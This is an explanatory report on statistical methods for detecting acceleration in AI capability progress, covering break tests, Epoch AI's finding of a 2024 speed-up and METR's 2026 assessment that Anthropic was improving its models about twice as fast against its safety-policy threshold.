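METR used the 2018–2024 baseline before Anthropic did, in a forecasting study published in August 2025. METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple. It defined tripling as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%.

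In Anthropic's example, where a normal year brings ninefold growth, METR's definition would require growth to average 729-fold a year for two years, compared with 81-fold if the pace only doubled. The two-year requirement rules out a brief surge. The definition doesn't depend on causes, so companies could meet it by buying chips much faster, though the forecasters thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. It also avoids the no-AI baseline by using growth that actually happened as the comparison.

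Measuring that growth is still difficult. METR defined the effective compute gained between two models as the extra computing power developers would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. No single benchmark covers models from 2018 to 2024, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge whether two models are equally good, based on the models' economic value.

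METR also described the tripling in plainer terms, as three years' worth of recent progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. This is a different baseline from 2018–2024. If progress in those three years was 1.5 times as fast as in 2018–2024, tripling it would mean 4.5 times the 2018–2024 pace. METR saw signs in the forecasters' explanations that some had interpreted the concepts differently, despite its efforts to define them carefully.

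Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also compares AI progress with the past, using historical rates as its baseline. By that standard, the constant-pace case is not an acceleration, even if AI is responsible for half of the progress. But "historical rates" could refer to any row of METR's table. If time horizons began to double every 60 days, progress would be 3.3 times as fast as the rate since 2019 but only 1.5 times as fast as the rate since 2024.

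## Statistical tests for a change of pace

Scores scatter around any trend, so an analyst who splits a steady series at enough different dates will find one after which progress looks faster. Statistical tests estimate how often scatter alone would produce a change in slope as large as the one in the data. They work fairly well on several years of past scores, but much less well on the two or three newest models, which safety rules are usually about.

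### A line with a bend

The simplest model of a change of pace is a straight line that bends once:

expected score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

Here t is the release date and k is the date of the bend. Before k the last term is zero, and the score rises by b points a year. After k it rises by b + c points a year, so

slope ratio = (b + c) / b

If b is 8 and c is 7, the pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year, and the slope ratio is about 1.9.

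The two halves of this line meet at the bend, so it has no way to represent a level jump. An analyst who suspects one can fit two separate lines, each with its own height and slope. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because giving them the same height and slope would reproduce the single line. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks whether the improvement is bigger than chance would explain:

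F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

S₁ is the sum of the squared distances from the single line, S₂ is the same sum for the two separate lines, and n is the number of models. The 4 is the total number of heights and slopes in the two-line fit, and the 2 is how many more that is than in the single line.

Suppose an analyst has 12 models, and splitting the line in two reduces the squared error from 40 to 18. F is then (22 / 2) / (18 / 8), or 4.9. If the trend had not changed, F would exceed 4.5 only 5% of the time, so the analyst would conclude that the trend had changed. The test covers height and slope together, so either a jump in level or a change of pace can produce this result.

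### Searching for the date

The 5% figure holds only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores, for instance because the first reasoning models came out then. More often, analysts try many dates and report the one where the break looks largest. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

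The remedy is to compare the largest F with a stricter critical value. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed taking the largest F over all candidate dates, and in 1993 Donald Andrews worked out the critical values. For a large sample, the 5% critical value rises from 3.0 to about 5.9 when height and slope can both change and the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. The F of 4.9 in the example would no longer count as evidence of a break. These values are only approximate for AI scores, because they assume a large sample with no underlying trend. An analyst with a dozen rising scores should simulate many series with no break and record the largest F in each.

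In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure finds the best dates for one break, then for two, and so on. It accepts another break only if the fit improves by more than a search over many possible dates would be likely to produce by chance. The procedure needs far more data than most AI companies' release histories contain.

*TasteVal* (2026) used a search of this kind on a measure of how efficiently models use computing power when they choose experiments in AI research. It tried every release date that left at least three models on each side, and F was largest in December 2025. Efficiency doubled every 14 months before then and every 3 months afterwards, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the later figure. Fixing the date at December 11 narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, because it no longer included uncertainty about the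 date.

They also ran the test with each model's ECI score in place of its release date. Efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before the break and with every 4.6 points after it. This research skill therefore began improving faster relative to general capability, and someone testing only the general index could have missed the change.

A test can find a significant break even if nothing happened on the estimated date. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026), a climate paper, proves that if the true trend is a smooth upward curve, such as a quadratic, a break test will almost certainly reject a straight line once there are enough data. This matters for AI because a new training method might produce a sudden bend, while a feedback loop that strengthens with each model would look more like a smooth curve.

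### Choosing between curves

To compare a bent line with a smooth curve, analysts need a method that does not automatically favour the more flexible one. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges each curve for its complexity:

BIC = n·ln(S / n) + p·ln(n)

S is the sum of squared errors, and p is the number of quantities the analyst estimated from the data, including the date of any break. A lower score is better. With 17 models, ln(n) is 2.8, so each extra quantity has to reduce the first term by more than 2.8 to be worth including.

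Cross-validation directly tests how well each curve predicts. The analyst fits each curve to part of the data and measures its error on the rest. For a trend, it makes sense to hold out the later scores. A common version fits the curves to the scores of early models, predicts the scores of models released in the following months, then adds one more model to the fit and repeats.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows what can go wrong without this step. It fitted S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons and forecast that capabilities would plateau in the near future. Because there were so few models, it judged the curves by their errors on the same data used to fit them. An S-curve and an exponential look alike until the S-curve begins to level off, so a close fit to past scores is weak evidence for either. The forecast also assumed that progress would level off unless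 there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. The paper appeared in February 2026, and by June the frontier on the ECI had risen by another 6 points.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a break in its own index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that had set a record when they came out. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, leaving out the ends of the period, and chose the one with the smallest squared error, April 8, 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

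The BIC, for which lower is better, was 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the bent one. Epoch AI calculates that someone who had thought the two equally likely should now favour the bend by 5.7 to 1. The published figures also imply that the bend removed about 42% of the squared error, which gives an F of about 10 for the change in slope. The threshold is 4.6 if the date of the bend was chosen in advance, and about 9 in the standard tables if it was found by searching the data. The bend narrowly passes the stricter test, but 17 models are a small sample for those tables.

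To see how much the answer depended on particular models, Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% interval for the slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but the increase in pace could be anywhere from about a third to a tripling. The earlier slope is especially uncertain because few benchmark scores exist for old models. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 118.6, with an interval that reached down to 104. The same analysis of METR's time horizons found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

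Epoch AI connects the speed-up with reasoning models, but its whole interval for the date of the speed-up falls before September 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared. This may be because it fitted a bent line, which cannot jump and so has to start climbing early. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On September 12, 2024, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the other and rising about 7.8 points a year faster. To follow both lines, a bent line would have to turn roughly where they cross, in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. An estimated break in the spring of 2024 is therefore compatible with a cause that arrived in the autumn.

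The study that dated the bend to April 2024 did not compare it with a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did so, with eight candidates:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump in level and change once |
| Bent line | One line, or two with a break, whichever has the lower BIC | Changes at most once |
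| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

The researchers fitted the curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. The researchers then added one observation at a time and measured how well each curve predicted the next six months.

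Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on all three measures. Reasoning models had a one-time gain and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others, so 2024 brought both a jump in level and a faster pace. Several smooth curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

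The researchers repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, and their broad conclusions stayed the same. One method drew a straight line between successive records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Cross-validation keeps later scores out of each fit, but it does not remove hindsight altogether. When the researchers chose to give reasoning models a separate line, they already knew that those models had been a success.

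On WeirdML, a single line gave the best predictions, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But the index included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could have gone undetected.

Epoch AI's September 2026 update found no second break in the public frontier. The 13 record-setting reasoning models, ending with Claude Fable 5, stayed close to one straight line, more than twice as steep as the line for earlier, non-reasoning models. By September 1, no later model in the data had beaten Fable 5, and the frontier had fallen about 2.7 points below the trend.

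### Whether the benchmarks caused the bend

The ECI and the time horizon cover many of the same models and overlapping skills, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The two measures therefore don't provide independent evidence of the acceleration of 2024. If the tests changed in similar ways as models improved, both measures could have started rising faster while the models went on improving at the same pace.

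The choice of new benchmarks could cause this in a capability index. People write benchmarks to separate the best current models, and many newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers were training reasoning models to do. As these tests make up more of the index, progress in those skills will count for more. The index's adjustments for difficulty and slope do not prevent this, because they assume every benchmark measures the same underlying ability.

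Time horizons have a related problem because METR's suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and a long task is a chain of steps that can each go wrong. If a model's reliability on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. A model that improves steadily at individual steps could therefore appear to speed up when the test moves on to longer tasks. It is debatable whether this is an artefact, since a model that completes 60% of ten-step tasks is much more useful than one that completes 35%.

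Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they found the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes unusually easy for AI to cross. This easy stretch cannot explain why growth was faster after it ended. If it had caused the acceleration, horizons should have grown fastest while models were crossing it and slowed down afterwards. METR's figures on its older task suite, which Epoch AI reproduces, show the opposite. From GPT-4, at 5 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 56 minutes, the horizon doubled about every 210 days. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes, it doubled about every 115 days. Opus 4.5's horizon was very uncertain, but even if the second period ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, the doubling time was about 175 days.

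A gradual change in the tests also fails to explain why reasoning and non-reasoning models released around the same time scored differently. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137.6 on the ECI, while its reasoning model o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7. Researchers could give both models the same tests, so the dates of the tests do not account for the 5-point gap. A selection of tests that favours reasoning could account for some of it.

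The lack of acceleration on WeirdML is equally consistent with an apparent acceleration created by the choice of tests and a real one limited to certain skills. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models on many problems. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The acceleration was probably real in the skills that developers trained for, but the slope ratio of 1.85 is less reliable as a figure for AI capability in general.

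An analyst could test more directly whether a change in the benchmarks caused the bend by refitting the index using only benchmarks that existed before 2024, at least until their scores approach the maximum. A better method would be to give old and new models the same wide-ranging set of tasks, including kinds of work that developers do not train for. If the bend remained, a change in the tests could not have caused it.

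### The slope ratio for Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced its own slope-ratio test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It fitted a two-piece line to the AECI scores of its record-setting models, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The three break points gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

An invented example shows why the range is so wide. A developer releases five models three months apart, with scores of 141, 144, 147, 150 and 153, rising steadily by 12 points a year. The sixth scores 162 instead of the expected 156 because of a one-time gain of 6 points. An analyst fits one line to the models up to the break and another from the break onwards.

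| Break placed at the model that scored | Models in the later part | Later pace, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 4 | 19 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 3 | 24 | 2.0 |
| 153 | 2 | 36 | 3.0 |

The lasting pace has not changed in this example, yet the analyst can report any slope ratio from 1.6 to 3.0, depending on where they place the break. A later break leaves fewer ordinary gains to dilute the large one. The latest break for Anthropic left only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released two months apart, in the later part. The top of Anthropic's range so reflects one unusual gain over a short interval and is poor evidence that the company was now progressing four times as fast.

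Anthropic checked the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio stayed reasonably stable. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to learn whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This could easily happen if the latest score is always based on the fewest suitable tests.

None of these checks can distinguish a level jump from a change of pace, but later models' scores can. Suppose the developer in the example returns to gaining 3 points every three months and releases models that score 165 and 168. With the break at the model that scored 153, the slope ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.0, then to 1.6. If the pace had tripled, the ratio would have stayed at 3.0.

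Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did not supply this evidence in April and May, although both fell on Anthropic's old trend line. They set no records, so under the company's method they left the slope ratio unchanged. Mythos 5 was the first model that could change it. Its score was almost exactly what the old pace predicted, and Anthropic cited this in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence of a single upward shift.

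The test was weak, however. The gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 had a standard error of about 2.7 points, judging by the scores' published intervals and assuming their errors were independent. Doubling the pace would have added only about 2.3 points in the nine weeks between the two models. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore have detected a real doubling only about one time in five. Anthropic's observed gain is about 1.5 times as likely at the old pace as at double that pace, which is very slight evidence against a doubling. Anthropic would have needed two models about six months apart to detect a doubling four times in five with the same precision. Some errors probably affected both scores and cancelled out, so the test may have been somewhat stronger than these figures suggest.

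METR reached a similar conclusion after separately testing Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. In a report that Anthropic quotes, METR called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It added that it would need more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

### Monitoring new models as they appear

A company that tests for acceleration after every release has to accept some false alarms or some delay. If it reacts to every model slightly above trend, it will often interrupt its work unnecessarily, but if it waits for overwhelming evidence, several more generations of models may come out before it acts. More precise scores reduce both problems, but at any given level of precision, reducing one increases the other.

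A rule that considers each model separately wastes information, because five models in a row that are each slightly above the trend are more remarkable than one. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page developed in the 1950s for industrial quality control, adds the evidence up. The company first divides each model's distance from the trend line by the typical distance, so that a standardised error of 1 is an ordinary miss on the high side. It then updates a running total:

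new sum = max(0, old sum + standardised error − allowance)

The allowance keeps small, routine errors from accumulating, and the sum never falls below zero, so a run of weak models cannot hide a later acceleration. The company investigates when the sum reaches a chosen alarm level. With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 3, five models might give these results:

| Model | Standardised error | Sum |
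|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth model. A company that reacted only to single errors of 2 or more, close to the usual 5% standard, would not have noticed the change.

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay before a real change is detected. The next table uses a standard approximation with an allowance of 0.5 and assumes that errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The delays shown are for a change after which models score, on average, one typical error above the trend.

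| Alarm level | Models until a false alarm, on average | Models until a true alarm, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

A company that tests eight models a year at an alarm level of 3 would have a false alarm about once in 15 years and would take about nine and a half months to notice the change. If it counted only record-setting models and set about four records a year, as Anthropic did before Mythos Preview, the same test would take about 19 months.

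A change of pace is easier to detect than these figures suggest, because the distance from the old line keeps growing. Suppose the old pace is 12 points a year, models come out every three months and the typical miss is 2 points. If the pace doubles, the average errors for the next two models are 1.5 and 3.0 times the typical miss, and the sum passes 3 at the second model, after six months. If the pace rises by only a quarter, the sum passes 3 at the fifth model, after 15 months, while a single error would be expected to reach twice the typical miss only at the sixth. The cumulative sum therefore adds little when the pace suddenly doubles. It is most useful for small increases, which are easier to dismiss when each model is judged separately.

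The sum also reacts to level jumps. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old line, and Mythos 5 was about the same distance above it. The typical miss is 2 points, so each model counts as an error of 2.9 typical misses. Among record-setting models, the sum would have gone from zero to 2.4 and then to 4.8, raising the alarm in June even though Mythos 5 had continued at the old pace. After an alarm, the company should restart the sum from a line shifted up to the new level. Another alarm would then be evidence that the pace had changed as well.

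Ho and colleagues studied how quickly a test could detect an acceleration across the whole industry. They simulated noisy benchmark scores for series of models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster. They then estimated capability from the scores, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold. When the noise was moderate and the acceleration affected every model, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

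Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference. A fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a doubling.

This speed came with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on series with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and length of the series. Suppose one period in ten contains a real doubling and the method always catches it. In 100 periods there would be 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. The researchers call the method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from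 the literature on sequential testing, which includes the cumulative sum. They recommend using their method to decide what to investigate.

The simulations were also easier than real monitoring in some ways. The accelerations were sudden, benchmarks became harder at a steady rate, and the data came from every developer's models. A single company has far fewer models, and an acceleration caused by AI might build up gradually.

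On real data, the method found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, which did not count as a detection because the threshold was 2. Epoch AI's interval for the same acceleration is 1.3 to 3.1, so the difference between 1.95 and 2 is meaningless. A safety rule that depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled will face the same difficulty, as METR did when it calculated a slope ratio for Anthropic later in 2026.

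## Whether Anthropic's progress had doubled by late 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. On November 10 it declared that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Between the two statements, METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a wide margin of error. Most of the dispute is about which baseline to use, which models to count and whether a forecast is enough, rather than about the scores themselves.

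### The August Risk Report

The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which assessed the models the company had on July 15, said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), this compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, and Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* pointed out that capability had also grown faster than a straight-line trend, though not fast enough to meet Anthropic's definition of a doubling.

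METR had access to a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

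Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the error were equally likely in either direction, the true figure would have an almost even chance of being above 2. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high lowers that chance somewhat. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because the public wording matched the central estimate but left out the company's view that it might already have passed 2.

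METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on November 5. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calls this an "early warning" threshold, which a company can cross well before its models become dangerous.

METR had also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning before this review. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in the February Risk Report inadequate, although it agreed that the risk was very low. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic had also relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing response as negative. By August, the company was at least estimating the acceleration directly.

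### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's larger study ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. During the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

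METR also received benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's tests of them.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR could disclose where Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move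 faster.

The company's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to Brinsa, METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason for the redactions and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

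Readers can therefore follow the benchmark analysis but not the rest of the case. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. METR is in a position to know, but it warns that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that warning applies to its own reading too. METR does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

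### How the analysis changes the slope ratio

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The conclusion applied to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell clearly whether the work is right. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

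The published evidence is a slope ratio calculated from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The main analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, or nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate in the year from October 2025. Other analytical choices gave different ratios.

| Analysis | Slope ratio | Difference from the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | n/a |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | about 1.7 | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
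| Models from all developers | 1.4 | Adds other companies' models |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Stretches or squeezes parts of the scale |
| dprkay's refit | 1.63 | Allows a level jump as well as a new slope |

The 95% interval around the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Read loosely as a probability, it implies about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled and almost no chance that it had stayed the same. But Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models for the fit or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed.

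An index has to convert percentages into points, and the same scores can represent a large or small recent gain depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty. Using the usual S-shaped curve means assuming that most of a benchmark's tasks are of middling difficulty, with a few very easy or very hard ones. On that curve, going from 90% to 95% takes about a third as much improvement as going from 50% to 90%. If the tasks were spread evenly from easy to hard, it would take only an eighth as much.

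The ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.1 if each point gained since October 2025 represented 58% as much progress as an earlier point, and rise to 2.9 if each represented about one and a half times as much. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores are not enough to determine which is right. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 reflects the uncertainty better than the narrower interval, although its ends may be less likely than its middle.

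When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. One is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, in which case some of the apparent gain since October 2025 had happened before then. If the recent pace is right, the earlier pace would have to be about 36% higher than in the main analysis to bring the ratio down to 1.4.

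The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. High scores from competitors' tuned models would make the benchmarks look easier than they are, so Anthropic's models would get less credit for solving the same tasks. In that case the 1.4 is too low and the 1.9 may be about right. New, confidential tasks would help decide between the two readings, because no developer would have tuned its models to them.

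### Unreleased models and the one-time jump

Through September, the scores of Anthropic's public models suggested a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, then a return to the old pace. The unreleased models made this harder to believe. Mowshowitz writes that including them raised the slope ratio to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model (Anthropic's smallest line).

Anthropic's slope ratio grew, which suggests more than a one-time jump, because after such a jump the ratio should shrink as later models return to the old pace. The size of the gain also points to more than a one-time jump. In his charts, dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which at a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15. A jump of 6 points on top of a normal year would have added only 21 points by October 2026, an average of 1.4 times the old pace.

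However, not all the unreleased models add much new information. METR's chart shows Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 on the same dates as public models and 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay takes these pairs to be different versions of the same underlying models. Model 4, which dprkay assumes belongs to the large Mythos class, scored very well and probably has more influence on the slope. Anthropic's test in April had a similar weakness, because its steep line also depended on the newest model.

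The ratio also depends on how analysts date the models. METR learned when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let it place these models on a timeline with the public ones. But companies often use a model internally before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. If an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest by when internal use began, the most recent interval would look too short. An error of six weeks over a year would turn a true ratio of 1.7 into 1.9.

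dprkay's own fit excludes the mid-sized Sonnet models and combines a jump at Mythos with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. It matches the data quite well. On this reading Anthropic had sped up for good, but its lasting pace had not doubled. METR's single bend and dprkay's jump with a milder bend give similar scores for October 2026 and different ones for the following year. At an old pace of 15 points, the next twelve months would bring about 29 points on METR's line and about 25 on dprkay's. Results from several more models would be needed to tell these apart.

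### Reasons the estimate could be too high or too low

METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, the slope ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

In a comment posted to his Shortform thread after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist gave a possible reason for the slow stretch. He argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and came from large-scale training of reasoning models. Anthropic's public scores show no acceleration in 2024, but their slope also roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company appears to have sped up only once, he suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same improvement arriving later.

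This would explain why Epoch AI found no second break in the public frontier while METR found one at Anthropic. It would also mean that METR's baseline period captured Anthropic's pace before the company had fully adopted a method its main competitor already used. But Anthropic had sold a model that could reason at length since February 2025, so it would have to have started the large-scale version of the training much later. A change of method in late 2025 could also have started an acceleration that AI then sustained.

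The benchmarks may also overstate the acceleration in Anthropic's work as a whole, because they mostly measure tasks with clear answers. An AI that completes more of these tasks helps a laboratory, but much of research is deciding what to try next, and METR could not tell how far the gains extended to such work.

However, METR thought the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a one-time jump. If the pace was still rising, a straight line fitted to the whole year would understate Anthropic's pace at the end of it. For example, if the pace rose steadily from its old level in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times that level over the year, it would have reached 2.8 times the old level by October 2026. A line with one bend cannot represent this steady rise, and a handful of models is too few to show the curve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,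 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration was due to AI is less certain still. It guessed about 80% by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold rise in research labour that a doubled pace might require, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much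 of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that much of the credit belongs to this computing power. METR had ruled out training compute, which is a different use of chips. But if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still indirectly caused the gains from those chips.

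### From "may imminently meet" to meeting the threshold

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in the registration statement for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. This was a change from the public Risk Report in August, which put the speed-up below 2, but it was consistent with the private version, which described a figure above 2 as plausible.

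On November 6, Cotra went further and concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She reasoned that progress was about twice as fast as before and that METR thought AI was the main reason it was still that fast. METR's central estimate is just about enough to meet the rule as she summarized it, but her summary leaves out the no-AI baseline.

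The full rule is stricter, because progress must also be double the no-AI pace. Set the old pace at 1, let r be the new pace and let s be AI's share of the acceleration. Other causes then raise the pace without AI to 1 + (1 − s)(r − 1), and the new pace is at least double this only if s is more than one half and

r ≥ 2s / (2s − 1)

If AI caused the whole acceleration, a pace of 2 is enough to cross the threshold. If AI caused 80% of it, which is METR's figure, a pace of 2 would have been 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The pace would then have to reach about 2.7, near the top of METR's interval. If AI's share is half or less, as Tadepalli argues, no acceleration is large enough. This calculation assumes that the effects of the different causes add up, and that every gain credited to something else would have happened without AI.

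The other baseline could also raise the requirement. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average pace over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest extended pace. If Anthropic had progressed at 18 points a year over an earlier run of three model generations, a recent pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

Cotra's conclusion is therefore hard to establish from METR's central estimates of past progress alone. It is stronger as a claim about what Anthropic should have expected, since the policy counts both expected and observed progress. A company has good reason to expect more acceleration when its pace has already roughly doubled, its models are taking over more of the research and its outside reviewers see no obvious bottleneck. METR had also seen forecasts for a future model that the public has not seen.

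Anthropic also relied on expectation when it declared the threshold met on November 10, five days after METR published its findings. Zinner reported that the company cited the models it expected to have and its overall rate of progress.

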